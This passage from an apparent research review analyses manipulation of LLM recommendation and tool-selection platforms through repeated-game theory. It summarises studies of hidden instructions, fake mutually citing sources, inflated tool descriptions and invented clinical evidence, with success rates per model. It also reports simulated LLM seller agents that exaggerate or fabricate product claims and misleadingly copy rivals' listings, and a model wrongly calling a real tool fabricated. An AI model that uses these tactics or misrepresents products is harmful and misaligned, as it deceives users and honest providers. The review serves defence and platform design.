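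In a fourth version, players did not know their partners but could give up 5 points to take 10 points from them. They cooperated 74.2% of the time. However, each punishment took points from both players, so groups realised only 65% of the possible gain from cooperation, compared with 60% without punishments and 82% with identification numbers.

Camera and Casari found that players tended to use the numbers to defect against people who had cheated them personally, and largely ignored how a partner had treated others. A reputation system would require them to act on both. Personal retaliation is enough to deter cheating in a group of four, where any two players meet in a third of rounds on average, but in a large market two players might never meet again.

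When partners are anonymous, cooperation is much lower in larger groups, and contagion did little to sustain it even among a dozen or so students. In groups of 14, cooperation fell to 23.6%, though these students played only one game and so had less chance to learn. Camera and Casari also cite an experiment by Duffy and Ochs in which players cooperated only 6.3% of the time, with groups of 6 to 14, less favourable payoffs and a 90% chance of another round.

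### Public feedback and lasting partnerships

*How Effective Are Electronic Reputation Mechanisms?* (Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels, 2004) reports the closest human analogue to a listing with a public record. In the experiment, a buyer and a seller each start a round with 35 cents. The buyer can keep the money or pay it to the seller for an item worth 50 cents to the buyer. If paid, the seller chooses whether to ship the item, which costs the seller 20 cents. An honest trade leaves each with 50 cents. If the seller cheats by not shipping, the seller ends up with 70 cents and the buyer with nothing.

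Bolton and colleagues ran three markets with 48 students in each. Each market lasted 30 rounds, and the students alternated between buying and selling. In the strangers market, no buyer met the same seller twice or knew anything about a seller's past. The feedback market used the same pairings, but buyers saw each seller's full shipping record before deciding. In the partners market, the same two people traded in every round.

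Buyers bought in 37% of rounds in the strangers market, 56% in the feedback market and 83% in the partners market. Trades in which the seller also shipped were 2.8 times as common in the feedback market as in the strangers market, and 1.8 times as common in the partners market as in the feedback market.

Feedback helped because buyers acted on it and sellers expected them to. Buyers bought 65% of the time when the seller had shipped the last order, but 33% when the seller had not. Sellers who shipped more often earned more overall. Trade collapsed in the last two rounds, when a good record was no longer worth much, so most of the honesty had been strategic.

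In standard reputation models, a seller's record deters cheating equally well whether the next buyer is an old partner or a stranger who has read it. Bolton and colleagues give two reasons why the feedback market still did worse than the partners market.

Buying from a seller without a record produces information that helps later buyers, but the first buyer bears the risk. In the feedback market, such a purchase left the buyer with 31 cents on average, less than the 35 cents from not buying. In the partners market, the same buyer could use the information in later rounds, and a first purchase left the buyer with 40 cents on average even before counting that benefit. Buyers trusted sellers without a record 93% of the time in the partners market and 77% in the feedback market.

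Buyers also blamed honest sellers for what others had done. When a seller had shipped the last order, buyers bought from that seller about 67% of the time if their own last purchase had arrived, but 58% if it had not. A seller who cheated therefore damaged trust in the whole market, and other sellers bore part of the loss, whereas between partners the cheat bore all of it.

An LLM platform can avoid both problems if it keeps a record and selects providers for all its users. It can try a new listing once and use the result in thousands of later selections, and it can avoid holding one provider's cheating against another. In these respects it is more like a lasting partner than a buyer in the feedback market. The problems are more likely to return if the platform only publishes ratings and leaves each user or developer to decide whom to trust.

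### LLM agents in the same games

Providers can have LLM agents write their listings, and these agents may respond to a repeated game differently from students. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, with and without reasoning. Stronger models have since replaced most of these. The researchers instructed each LLM to maximise its own points and did not name the games in the prompts.

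The LLMs played four games:

- The prisoner's dilemma had payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0.
- In a public goods game, three players decided whether to pay into a pot, which grew by half before all three shared it equally.
- In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each named a price from $2 to $5, and the one with the lower price gained at the other's expense.
- In a trust game, one player decided how much to invest with another, who decided whether to share the returns.

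Tewolde and colleagues compared play in a single round with play under several mechanisms. Under repetition, an LLM kept the same partners, had an 80% chance of another round, and saw the results of the last three rounds. Under reputation, its partners changed every round, but it saw a record of their recent results with others. A fuller version of this record also covered the partners' earlier partners. Other mechanisms let the LLMs delegate their moves to a mediator whose plan everyone knew, or sign contracts that attached payments to particular moves.

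The table shows how much of the possible gain the LLMs achieved, where 0% means that everyone defected and 100% that everyone cooperated.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% |
| Reputation, simple record | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% |
| Reputation, fuller record | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% |
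| Mediator | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% |
| Contracts | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% |

In the prisoner's dilemma, these percentages are also the rates of cooperation, because each cooperative move adds one point to the total. The δ of 0.8 is well above both the threshold δ* for this game, 0.5, and the stricter threshold, 0.67. The LLMs cooperated 77% of the time with fixed partners but only 41% of the time with changing partners whose records they could see.

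An LLM does not remember earlier rounds, but repetition still worked because the experiment supplied the recent history in each prompt. Cooperation was lower with the fuller record, even though that record lets a player tell retaliation from unprovoked defection. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that LLMs may handle long histories poorly.

The LLMs' reasoning under reputation suggests another difficulty, since it mentioned uncertainty about the other players in 58% of decisions but hardly ever mentioned reciprocity. The LLMs defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round, but they did not reward good conduct, and cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history. This does not prove that an LLM would prefer a newcomer to an established provider, because nobody had a history in the first round and cooperation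 may have declined afterwards regardless of history.

Tewolde and colleagues contrast their result with an experiment in which people gave more under indirect than under direct reciprocity. That experiment studied whether people who had received help went on to help someone else, which does not require a record. Bolton and colleagues' feedback and partners markets are a closer comparison, and people in them also cooperated more with lasting partners.

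Contracts did best, but like deposits, they need someone to verify each move and enforce the payments.

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated users gradually switching to whichever LLMs earned the most. Without any mechanism, the average gain fell from 7% to 2%. Under repetition it rose from 59% to 99%, and with mediators or contracts it reached nearly 100%. Providers that chose their LLM agents by profit would therefore drift towards manipulation where it went unpunished and away from it where repetition made honesty more profitable. However, the simulation only changed how common the six LLMs were, and none of them could learn new strategies. It also left out reputation, because the changing partners made it impossible to compare the LLMs in the same way, so it did not test how agents would adapt to a platform's record.

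### Hidden moves and new names

In the laboratory, the strangers and feedback markets differed only in what buyers knew, so the extra trade must have come from the record. In a real market, providers with good records may also sell better products, so the effect of the record is harder to isolate.

The experiments achieve this by simplifying the game. Players know the rules and payoffs, and nobody can join or leave mid-game. The organisers also record every move correctly, whereas real providers can hide theirs. Dal Bó and Fréchette cite an experiment by Aoyagi and Fréchette in which cooperation rose with the accuracy of the signal players received. Real records also have gaps. Bolton and colleagues mention that eBay users left feedback after only about half of their trades.

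Students may also be kinder than firms. Even in the strangers market, where cheating had no consequences, sellers shipped about 36% of the time. This was not enough to keep trade going, and Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels (2004), in *Trust among Internet Traders*, conclude that sellers' own honesty needs the support of a feedback system. *Social preferences under the shadow of the future* reports that cooperation can stay high when prosocial people are grouped together, but a platform open to everyone cannot count on such groups.

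Sellers in the feedback market could not change their names, and the results suggest that this mattered. Buyers trusted sellers without a record 77% of the time, more often than they trusted sellers who had just shipped an order. A seller gains 35 cents by cheating a buyer and 15 cents by shipping. A seller who cheated and took a free new name after every sale would therefore gain about 27 cents a round, compared with about 10 cents for one who always shipped. But the 77% comes largely from early rounds, when most sellers were new, and buyers would soon learn to distrust unfamiliar names if sellers kept changing theirs. Honest newcomers would then face the initial distrust that Friedman and Resnick describe as dues.

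## Tests of how much manipulation gains a provider

The experimenters chose the payoffs in the laboratory, but researchers have to measure them for real listings. They have done this by rewriting web pages and tool descriptions and counting how often an LLM picks them. These tests estimate the payoffs of a single round. If only one provider manipulates its listing, the result shows what that provider gains (T compared with R) and what its honest rivals lose (R compared with S). Estimating Q requires a test in which every provider manipulates, and few researchers have run one. Martinez warns that tests with a lone manipulator do not predict where a market will end up.

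### Live search engines and plugins in 2024

In a study first posted in June 2024, Nestaas and colleagues introduced the term "preference manipulation attack" for text on a web page or in a plugin's documentation that leads an LLM to favour the attacker's offer over competing ones. They put 50 pages about invented cameras, books and news outlets on their own website and asked Bing Copilot and Perplexity for recommendations. The pages ranked too low for ordinary searches to find, so they named the website in their requests. The results therefore apply to pages that have already reached the LLM's context.

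When neither of two similar cameras' pages contained an attack, Bing always recommended both. After camera A's page gained a hidden instruction, Bing was 2.5 times as likely to recommend A as B. A's rate could not rise above 100%, so the attack must have worked by lowering B's rate, to 40% or less. If Bing still always recommended A, and buyers chose evenly among the cameras it named, A's share of sales would rise from 50% to 80%. T would therefore exceed R, even though Bing recommended A no more often than before.

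In another test, an attack made Bing recommend an invented camera slightly more often than real ones from Nikon and Fujifilm, which it recommended 57.9% of the time. To check that the effect did not depend on artificial requests, Nestaas and colleagues also used two existing pages about their own research group, both among the top five results for its name. They gave one page a footnote that dismissed other sources about the group. Bing Copilot and Perplexity then often did not cite the group's main website, which was the top result in an ordinary search.

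The plugin tests ran locally with GPT-4 and Claude 3, so the manipulated plugins never appeared in a store. An attack made the LLM up to 7.2 times as likely to choose a news plugin over its competitors, and in some cases raised the plugin's selection rate from 0% to over 90%. Mild praise was not enough, but wildly exaggerated claims worked without any instruction to the LLM, so a filter that caught only instructions would have missed them.

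Microsoft added protections to Bing after Nestaas and colleagues reported the attacks in March 2024, so these figures describe earlier versions of the systems.

### Several attackers at once

Nestaas and colleagues then had Bing and Perplexity choose among four products, varying the number of product pages that contained attacks from zero to four. They report that honest providers always had an incentive to attack, because doing so raised their recommendation rate relative to their competitors'. But when all four providers attacked, they all got fewer recommendations than when none did. The researchers call this a form of multi-player prisoner's dilemma.

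The paper's chart gives an unexplained number for each additional attacker: 0.00, +0.32, +0.28 and −0.16 for Bing, and −0.05, +0.17, −0.07 and −0.99 for Perplexity. These may be the changes in a provider's recommendation rate when it joined the attackers. If so, the first attacker gained no recommendations of its own, as in the two-camera test, and the fourth lost some. On Perplexity, the last honest provider would have gone from being recommended almost always to almost never. It would have done better to stay honest, so S would exceed Q and the game would not be a prisoner's dilemma at that point.

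The plugin results also differed between LLMs. GPT-4 Turbo could call several plugins for one request. News plugins always gained by attacking, but GPT-4 Turbo chose them less often overall when several attacked, which fits a dilemma. Claude 3 Opus chose only one plugin per request, and without attacks it preferred a neutral plugin that advertised news from many outlets. A single attacker could override this preference, but when several attacked, Claude returned to the neutral plugin or chose none. The attackers had few selections to lose, so R is very unlikely to have exceeded Q for them.

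### Text on someone else's page

A provider can also attack from a page it does not appear to own. Nestaas and colleagues invented a newspaper, the *Nachmittag Post*, and planted text on an unrelated page to make Bing cite only that newspaper. The attack succeeded at most 25% of the time, far less often than direct attacks, and worked best when the planted text was on the last page Bing read. Such attacks succeeded more often against Perplexity than against Bing.

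The low success rate may matter less than the difficulty of assigning blame. If a platform punished every provider that benefited from manipulation, providers would have a reason to frame their rivals. The first version of the paper mentions an older form of this trick in a footnote, where a company uses forbidden SEO techniques to promote a competitor in the hope that the search engine will punish that competitor.

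### Search models in 2026

Hidden instructions have become much less effective. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested 13 LLMs on 44 requests for recommendations in health, finance, law and consumer technology. They replaced one to three of the ten search results with manipulated ones, using stored results so that nothing false reached the web. An attack succeeded if the LLM recommended the product the attacker was promoting. The table shows the success rates for all 13 LLMs combined and for three individually.

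| Kind of manipulation | All 13 LLMs | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | 0.3% | 0% | 0% | 2.3% |
| Hidden false evidence | 2.4% | 0% | 0% | 18.2% |
| Misleading search snippet | 1.2% | 0% | 0% | 2.3% |
| One fake authority | 14.2% | 0% | 0% | 27.3% |
| Several fake sources that agree | 24.8% | 0% | 2.3% | 72.7% |
| Fake sources that cite each other | 37.2% | 0% | 2.3% | 65.9% |
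| All attacks | 13.4% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 31.4% |

The LLMs rarely followed instructions but often accepted false evidence. With Gemini 3 Flash, one fake source succeeded 39% of the time, two that agreed with each other succeeded 55% of the time, and three succeeded 77% of the time. Adding copies of the same source did not help, and neither did a higher place in the search results. To succeed more often, a manipulator therefore has to write several different pages. This takes only a little more work than writing one line of hidden text, and it spreads the evidence across sites that may have no visible connection to the provider.

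If every attack fails, T is R minus the cost of attacking, so a provider does better to stay honest whatever its rivals do, and there is no dilemma. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest to this, with no successful attacks in 264 attempts, but the true success rate could still be about 1%, which could make attacks worthwhile if they cost almost nothing. The test also used the same attack texts for every LLM, whereas a real provider can keep revising its text until something works. Even failed attacks sometimes moved an answer noticeably towards the attacker's product. This happened in 15% of the failed attacks that used fake sources citing each other.

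Resistance can also hurt honest providers. Chen and colleagues asked LLMs about skills, which are add-ons that give an assistant new abilities. When several fake sources recommended an invented skill, GPT-5.4-mini told users to install it in 17 of 18 cases and GPT-5.5 in 16, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. But in eight of ten requests without any attack, Claude dismissed a real assistant, OpenClaw, or its skills as fabricated or unsafe. If an LLM resists manipulation by distrusting unfamiliar offers, R falls along with T.

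A warning in the prompt about injections and misinformation lowered the attacks' overall success rate from 31.4% to 24.6% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 17.4% to 6.1% for MiniMax-M2.7. Chen and colleagues argue that platforms need to check where claims come from and whether apparently separate sources are independent. Their tests had only one attacker at a time, so they do not measure what rivals gain when several of them invent evidence.

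### Tool descriptions

The gains from manipulation are larger when LLMs choose tools, where they have less to compare. Faghih and colleagues combined several edits in a tool's description, including an unfounded claim of superiority, a claim that OpenAI trusted the tool, and a usage example. GPT-4.1 then correctly used the edited tool in 75.6% of cases and an otherwise identical rival in 6.2%, a ratio of about 12 to 1. For Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the ratio was about 11 to 1.

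The results for GPT-4.1 give three of the four payoffs. When the two tools had identical descriptions, each received correct calls in 46.9% of cases (R), averaged over both orders. When one description added only the claim of superiority and the advice to call the tool whenever possible, that tool received correct calls in 78.3% of cases (T) and its rival in 10.5% (S). Faghih and colleagues did not test two listings with the same edit against each other, so there is no direct figure for Q.

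Their contests between different edits suggest that Q is close to R. OpenAI's o4-mini never correctly used a plainly described tool when the rival's description contained a claim of superiority. But when both descriptions contained strong claims, it split its calls between the tools, and their combined rate of correct use was 85.5%. The combined rate was 85.8% when one description was plain and the other only had a more professional tone. The claims moved calls between tools but did not reduce the total, so two providers who both manipulated would lose only what they spent doing it.

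Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, tested praise separately from other changes to a tool's description. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, had to call one of two tools. Adding four kinds of praise at once raised a tool's share of the calls from 53% to 96% with nano and from 47% to 90% with mini. Most of this praise, such as "world-class", was too vague to be false, so it is disputed whether it counts as manipulation or ordinary advertising. Adding a verifiable detail, such as how often a weather forecast is updated, raised the share by 28 percentage points with nano and 40 with mini. An honest provider can therefore compete by giving useful facts, though with nano they raised the share less than the full set of praise did.

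Praise also led the models to choose unsuitable tools. Nano picked a tool whose stated limit was too small for the task, such as one that could email three people when the user needed to reach 120, 16% of the time without praise and 51% of the time with it. The models overlooked a limit mainly when they had to compare numbers, and neither ever picked a praised tool that did not cover the required region or language.

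In earlier exploratory trials, all five models preferred promotional descriptions to neutral ones. DeepSeek-V3 chose the promotional listing 95% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 68%. When only one of five tools had a promotional description, DeepSeek-V3, o4-mini and GPT-5.4-mini picked it in every trial, while Claude picked it in 47%, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

Wang also tested defenses a platform could use. When each tool's limits were shown in separate fields, without the provider's sales text, nano chose the suitable tool 88% of the time, up from 49%. A "Sponsored" label reduced the advantage of promotional listings by 26 to 34 points in four of the five models, whereas a warning in the system prompt affected only Claude. If a platform hides sales text from the LLM, providers gain nothing by writing praise, although they could still enter false limits in the fields.

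Accurate technical information may matter even more than praise. In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) changed one part of a tool's listing at a time and tested five LLMs, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The specification of a tool's inputs had the largest and most consistent effect. Changing the name of an email tool's "to" field to "recipient_id" reduced the tool's share of calls to between 1% and 10% when it competed with an unchanged rival. Explaining the inputs in the description usually helped a tool, while the names of tools and servers had weaker and less consistent effects.

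When a user wanted to copy someone in on an email and only one tool had a field for this, all five LLMs chose that tool, even when it was listed second. So an honest tool can be chosen if it fits the request better. But the provider also writes the specification, and Li and colleagues did not test tools that declared inputs they could not handle. Faghih and colleagues propose giving LLMs a record, in the sense used here, of how tools have behaved, which a trusted third party or a decentralised system would collect from other agents.

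### When rivals copy the same strategy

Even honest optimisation gains a provider less as more providers adopt it. In *C-SEO Bench*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) rewrote product descriptions and web pages to make them more persuasive, better structured or easier to read, without hidden instructions, and measured how much earlier an LLM cited the rewritten text. With GPT-4o-mini, only three of 54 combinations of method and subject produced a significant gain. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, none did, and every method moved retail products down the list on average.

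The best rewriting method moved retail products up by 0.36 places with GPT-4o-mini, while putting a product first in the LLM's context moved it up by 2.77. Ordinary search ranking therefore mattered far more than rewriting. As Puerto and colleagues increased the number of products using the same method from one to ten, the average gain shrank towards zero. This is nearly inevitable when gains are measured by place in a list, because one product can move up only if another moves down. The experiment shows that the gain from being the only one to optimise disappears when others do the same, but it could not have detected an overall loss of recommendations.

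*Beyond the Vacuum* (2026) measures a page's visibility by how much of an answer draws on it and how early. Existing optimisation methods did steadily worse as more competitors optimised their pages. When 80% of competitors did so, pages that used a single technique were less visible than the unoptimised baseline, which suggests that R exceeds Q for them. But Martinez notes that under some measures the shares of an answer add up to one. A page can then lose share only if others gain it, so R cannot exceed Q for every provider.

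*Incumbent Advantage* (Chu and Hou, 2026) has the clearest measurement of what happens as manipulation spreads. Chu and Hou gave GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash ten skincare products with the same specifications, one from an established brand and nine from invented brands. They then added fabricated clinical evidence for some of the invented brands. The paper compares this with ordinary marketing, but an invented trial is a false claim and therefore manipulation. The last column below shows the recommendations that the established brand lost, divided by the number of invented brands that used fabricated evidence.

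| Challengers that manipulate | Established brand's share | Share of each manipulator |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | – |
| 1 | 19.8% | 80.2% |
| 3 | 55.0% | 15.0% |
| 6 | 75.4% | 4.1% |
| 9 | 93.8% | 0.7% |

A lone manipulator took most of the market. When all nine challengers made similar claims, the claims no longer set any of them apart, and the LLMs went back to recommending the familiar brand. Honest challengers received no recommendations in any of the 1,414 trials in which at least one other challenger manipulated.

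Chu and Hou call this a prisoner's dilemma, but the payoffs do not fit. When nobody manipulates, the established brand gets every recommendation, so a challenger's payoff, R, is zero. A challenger that stays honest while others manipulate also gets nothing, so S is zero too. A prisoner's dilemma requires R > Q > S, which is impossible if R equals S. If manipulation is free, all nine challengers do slightly better when they all manipulate than when they all stay honest. If it costs 5% of the market's value, manipulation is still profitable when three challengers do it but not when six do, so some would manipulate and others would stay out. The established brand and its customers bear the harm, and the challengers have no honest income to protect by cooperating.

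An LLM's resistance to manipulation also depends on the situation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected every attack by Chen and colleagues. But when Chu and Hou gave one of two otherwise identical products moderately worded clinical claims, Claude chose it over the established brand 55% of the time. This is probably because the web searches gave Claude real alternatives with real evidence, whereas it had little besides the claims to distinguish the identical products. More aggressive claims lowered the success rate to 8.8% with Claude but raised it to 92.5% with GPT-4o-mini and 100% with Gemini 3 Flash. Subtle claims succeeded only 12% to 15% of the time with all three LLMs.

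### Whether the payoffs form a dilemma

The answer varies with the LLM and with what providers stand to lose.

| Setting | Does T exceed R? | Does R exceed Q? |
|---|---|---|
| Bing and Perplexity, 2024 | Yes, as a share of sales | Yes, as the LLMs made fewer recommendations |
| News plugins, GPT-4 Turbo | Yes | Yes |
| News plugins, Claude 3 Opus | Yes | Hardly, as the plugins had little to lose |
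| Web search, most resistant LLMs of 2026 | No, or barely | Not tested |
| Web search, other LLMs of 2026 | Probably | Not tested |
| Interchangeable tools, 2025 and 2026 | Yes | Probably only by the cost of manipulating |
| Unknown skincare brands | Yes | No, before costs |

The evidence that R clearly exceeds Q comes mainly from the 2024 tests, in which the LLMs could recommend fewer products or none. Wang's models, by contrast, had to call exactly one tool. If both providers praise their tools equally, each gets half the calls, just as when neither does, but both have paid for the praise. Wang also calls this a prisoner's dilemma, and the payoffs are in the right order, but repetition can hardly solve it because R exceeds Q only by the cost of the praise.

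Wang estimates that the full set of praise multiplies a tool's odds of selection by about 23 with GPT-5.4-nano. In a market of two equal tools, a provider that praises its tool alone would get 96% of the calls instead of 50%. If the praise costs 1% of the market's value, the grim-trigger threshold is 0.98. If a patient provider's listing has a 1% chance each day of becoming worthless, the threat of retaliation would deter it only if its rival reacted within about two days.

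If mutual praise reduced total calls by only 8%, because people got unsuitable tools and stopped asking, the threshold would fall to 0.90 and the rival would have about ten days to react. None of these tests measured whether users leave, so R − Q remains the least certain part of the payoff table.

Exclusion by the platform does not depend on that number. If an honest tool earns 100 a day, praise on this scale would add about 92 a day. Under the exclusion condition with δ = 0.999, permanent exclusion deters this gain even if detection takes almost three years on average. It does not deter the gain if the offender can return under a new name for 25. Exclusion cannot deter the unknown skincare brands, because they earn nothing while they are honest.

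## Simulated markets with and without a record of past conduct

Single-round tests measure what a provider gains from one change to its listing. Researchers have also simulated markets in which LLM agents act as sellers and repeatedly rewrite their listings, in one case for twenty rounds. These simulations can show whether sellers avoid manipulation when there is no penalty for it, and whether a record of their past conduct changes their behavior.

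### Twenty rounds without a record

*Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) built a market in which past conduct could not affect later choices. The researchers took ten popular data-collection tools for Amazon and ten for Instagram from Apify, an online marketplace for such tools. Each question asked for one fact about one target, such as a product's price or an account's follower count. Thirty targets and twelve kinds of fact made 360 questions per platform. The researchers had already run every tool on every target, so they knew which tools could answer which questions. The best Amazon tool could answer 92% of the Amazon questions and four others could answer none, although all ten were presented as Amazon data tools.

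An LLM agent wrote the listing for each tool. Before each round, it saw the tool's original description, input specification and a real sample of its output, along with all current listings and how often buyers had chosen each tool in the last round. Its instructions were to get the tool chosen more often in the next round, and did not mention honesty or exaggeration. The buyers were two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. They saw only a code name and a description of up to 300 characters for each tool, and had to choose one tool. Every question started a new session, so buyers could not learn from earlier bad results.

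Although the rounds repeated, they lacked the incentives of a repeated game, because buyers could not punish a false claim later and sellers had no memory of earlier rounds. A seller that cares only about the next round's selections also has, in effect, a discount factor (δ) of zero.

In all 20 markets, one for each combination of platform, buyer and five seller models, the listings came to claim more kinds of data, which Tang and colleagues call "toolflation". Some of the new claims were for data that the tool returned for fewer than half of the targets. On Amazon, the vendors' original descriptions averaged 0.4 such claims. The average rose to between 0.9 and 1.6 under four of the seller models and to 5.6 under Gemini 3.8 Flash.

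The table shows the results for Amazon over the last five rounds. The ranges give the results for the two buyers.

| Listings written by | Best tool's share of selections | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Original vendors | 63% | 87–89% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 91–92% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49% | 83–93% |
| Grok 4.6 | 47% | 89–94% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21% | 87–90% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11% | 29–31% |

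Under the first four models, buyers kept choosing tools that could answer their questions, and often chose better than before because the new listings were more specific. Under three of these models, the best tool still lost many selections to other capable tools.

With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the sellers copied the most popular listings until buyers could no longer tell the tools apart. In one round, six Amazon tools opened with the same sentence. The buyers then chose the first tool listed for 61% to 79% of questions. Because the order was random, their success rate on Amazon fell to about 30%, close to the 28% expected from random choice. On Instagram it fell from 77% to 40%, compared with 35% expected from random choice.

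One of the Amazon tools was a database of sellers' contact details that could not answer any of the questions. Claude Code never chose it while its listing described it accurately, but chose it up to 53 times in a round when the listing presented it as a product-data tool. The tool's seller twice went back to describing it as a database of sellers, and both times Claude Code stopped choosing it until the listing copied the product tools again.

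### Restraint without sanctions

The market had no penalty for exaggeration, so the restraint of the other four seller models must have come from the models themselves or from the software their vendors supply with them. This restraint protected buyers, but it is not cooperation in the repeated-game sense, because it did not depend on the expectation of a later reward.

The sellers did not face a prisoner's dilemma as a group either. Each buyer had to choose exactly one tool, so the ten sellers always shared 360 selections a round, however much they exaggerated. Like the unknown skincare brands in the single-round tests, the weak tools had no selections to lose, so their sellers would have had no reason to hold back even with a memory. Exaggeration harmed buyers and the sellers of the better tools.

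Tang and colleagues also tested the effect of the sellers' instructions by rerunning some of the Amazon markets for ten rounds. With Gemini's sellers, buyers' success in the later rounds was 41% under the original instructions. It rose to 94% when an added sentence told the sellers to describe only what their tools return, and fell to 30% when the instructions said instead that revenue depended entirely on selection. Neither change had much effect on GPT-5.6 Sol's sellers.

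A single sentence in the instructions can prevent the collapse, but the provider writes those instructions and may gain by leaving the sentence out. A provider can also choose a less restrained model. All ten sellers in a market used the same model, so the experiment does not show how much one exaggerating seller would gain against nine restrained ones.

### Publishing what tools return

Platforms can already observe which data each tool returns when people use it. Tang and colleagues propose showing this next to the provider's description, which would make the provider's claims checkable. In economic theory, sellers of good products disclose their quality when buyers can verify it, and buyers infer that sellers who don't are offering worse products.

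The researchers did not test this proposal, but their data suggest that even a crude record would help. A buyer who knew only each tool's overall success rate, and always chose the tool with the highest, would have answered 92% of the Amazon questions. That is slightly more than buyers answered with the vendors' original descriptions and about three times what they answered under Gemini 3.8 Flash.

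A platform could also let the record influence the choice directly. *RATED* (2026) treats tool selection as a bandit problem. The system picks a tool from search results based on its relevance to the request and its recent reliability. It then learns whether that call succeeded, but nothing about the tools it did not call.

The value of such a record depends on what counts as success. If a call succeeds whenever it runs without an error, a tool that returns the wrong data will keep a good record. Tang and colleagues propose a stricter test, which compares the kinds of data a tool returns with the kinds it claims to return. A tool that returns the right kind of data with false values would still pass.

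### A penalty driven by complaints

Platforms often cannot tell whether a claim is true. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated a platform that has to rely on complaints. Thirty LLM merchants sold products from real brands' catalogues. Each merchant saw some of its product's true attributes, along with its rivals' listings, and then wrote its own listing. An added attribute with no basis in the catalogue, such as "waterproof", counted as a fabrication. Merchants could see their star rating, their sales and their notes from earlier rounds.

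Even when instructed to be honest, merchants under competitive pressure fabricated 63% to 80% of the attributes they added, depending on the model. However, the prompts that applied the pressure conflicted with the request for honesty. One made beating competitors the merchant's only objective, and another included an instruction to ignore generic disclaimers. This conflict may explain why a similar request had worked so well with Gemini's sellers, whose instructions contained no such statements.

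Misled buyers sometimes complain, but satisfied buyers also complain by mistake, and the platform cannot tell the two apart. The researchers' penalty, CARP, reduces a merchant's reputation each round by

c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ).

Here r is the merchant's current reputation, from 0 to 1, and D is its complaint rate. The platform ignores complaints up to an allowance, τ. c sets the overall severity of the penalty, and λ makes it harsher for merchants with a better reputation. Reputation also recovers a little each round, and merchants with a better reputation sell more.

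The allowance, τ, protects honest merchants from mistaken complaints. In the simulation, 5% of satisfied buyers complain by mistake, and the platform sets τ at 1.5 times that rate, or 7.5%. A platform that does not know this rate can estimate it from the merchants with the fewest complaints, but only if enough merchants are nearly honest. If almost all merchants exaggerated, as Gemini's sellers did, even those with the fewest complaints would be misleading buyers, and the allowance would be too generous.

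The penalty rises with reputation because Yang and colleagues assume that buyers examine a trusted seller's claims less closely. In their simulation, a misled buyer is about 4.6 times as likely to complain about a merchant with the worst reputation as about one with the best, which gives λ = 3.6. If complaints exceed the allowance by ten percentage points, a five-star merchant loses 0.46c and a one-star merchant 0.17c. A real platform would need audits to work out the ratio of complaint rates, because it cannot tell from complaints alone which buyers a merchant misled.

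The researchers compared CARP with five other penalties and with no penalty at all. The table shows how much of their sales honest merchants kept.

| Policy | How it works | Honest merchants' sales |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Complaints have no effect | 100% |
| Flat penalty | Reputation falls by three times the complaint rate | 91% |
| Moving average | Recent complaints count more | 96% |
| Beta reputation | Averages a merchant's whole history | 96% |
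| Cumulative sum | Acts once excess complaints add up to a threshold | 96% |
| CARP without the allowance | Every complaint counts | 89% |
| CARP | Only complaints above the allowance count | 100% |

CARP also had the lowest combined total of misled buyers and lost honest sales with all four LLMs. But under every policy, merchants received a short note telling them to reconsider their listing whenever their reputation fell, so the comparison shows which penalty works best with this note, but not what the penalty achieves alone.

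### Diverting buyers or changing sellers

A penalty can protect buyers by sending them to other merchants or by making the offender stop. Yang and colleagues separated the two effects by running the market for six rounds in four versions:

- no penalty and no note
- no penalty, with a neutral note about the listing's organisation and wording
- the CARP penalty with the neutral note
- the CARP penalty with a reflection note, called SPARC, after a loss of reputation

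The neutral note made almost no difference, with or without the penalty. Merchants lost reputation and sales but kept fabricating about as much as before. Only the reflection note changed their behaviour. When it stayed in place after the first loss of reputation, the share of fabricated additions fell by about 60 percentage points for Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3, the two models that fabricated most, by 17 points for GPT-4.1-mini, and by 34 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the note appeared only in the round after a loss, merchants started fabricating again as soon as their reputation recovered.

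Yang and colleagues go too far in concluding that the merchants became honest out of self-interest. They point out that the note never mentions honesty, but it does instruct the merchant to reverse its last change, with the warning that "whatever you CHANGED in your last listing is hurting you", even if it does not name the false claim. The researchers also report that merchants became honest even when there was no penalty for lying, if the note appeared in every round. The merchants may therefore have been responding mainly to the note's wording, with the penalty determining when they read it.

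In another version, merchants were told in every round's prompt that false claims lead to complaints, a worse reputation and fewer sales. Those who faced the penalty often repeated this reasoning but still fabricated about half of their additions.

These results matter for the thresholds from repeated-game theory, which assume that sellers understand what they will lose by making a false claim. A merchant that does not connect its lost sales to its claims behaves as if δ were zero, however valuable its future is. In the prisoner's dilemma experiments, LLMs responded to repetition when the prompt supplied the history of play, but a prisoner's dilemma has only two moves, whereas a merchant that changes several attributes at once has to work out which of them caused the complaints.

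A platform does not normally control a merchant's prompt, so it could not insert the reflection note. It could, however, notify a merchant of each loss of reputation and identify the claims buyers complained about. Owners might also change a merchant's instructions or model when sales fall. The simulation had no owners, and its five or six rounds would have left them little time to react.

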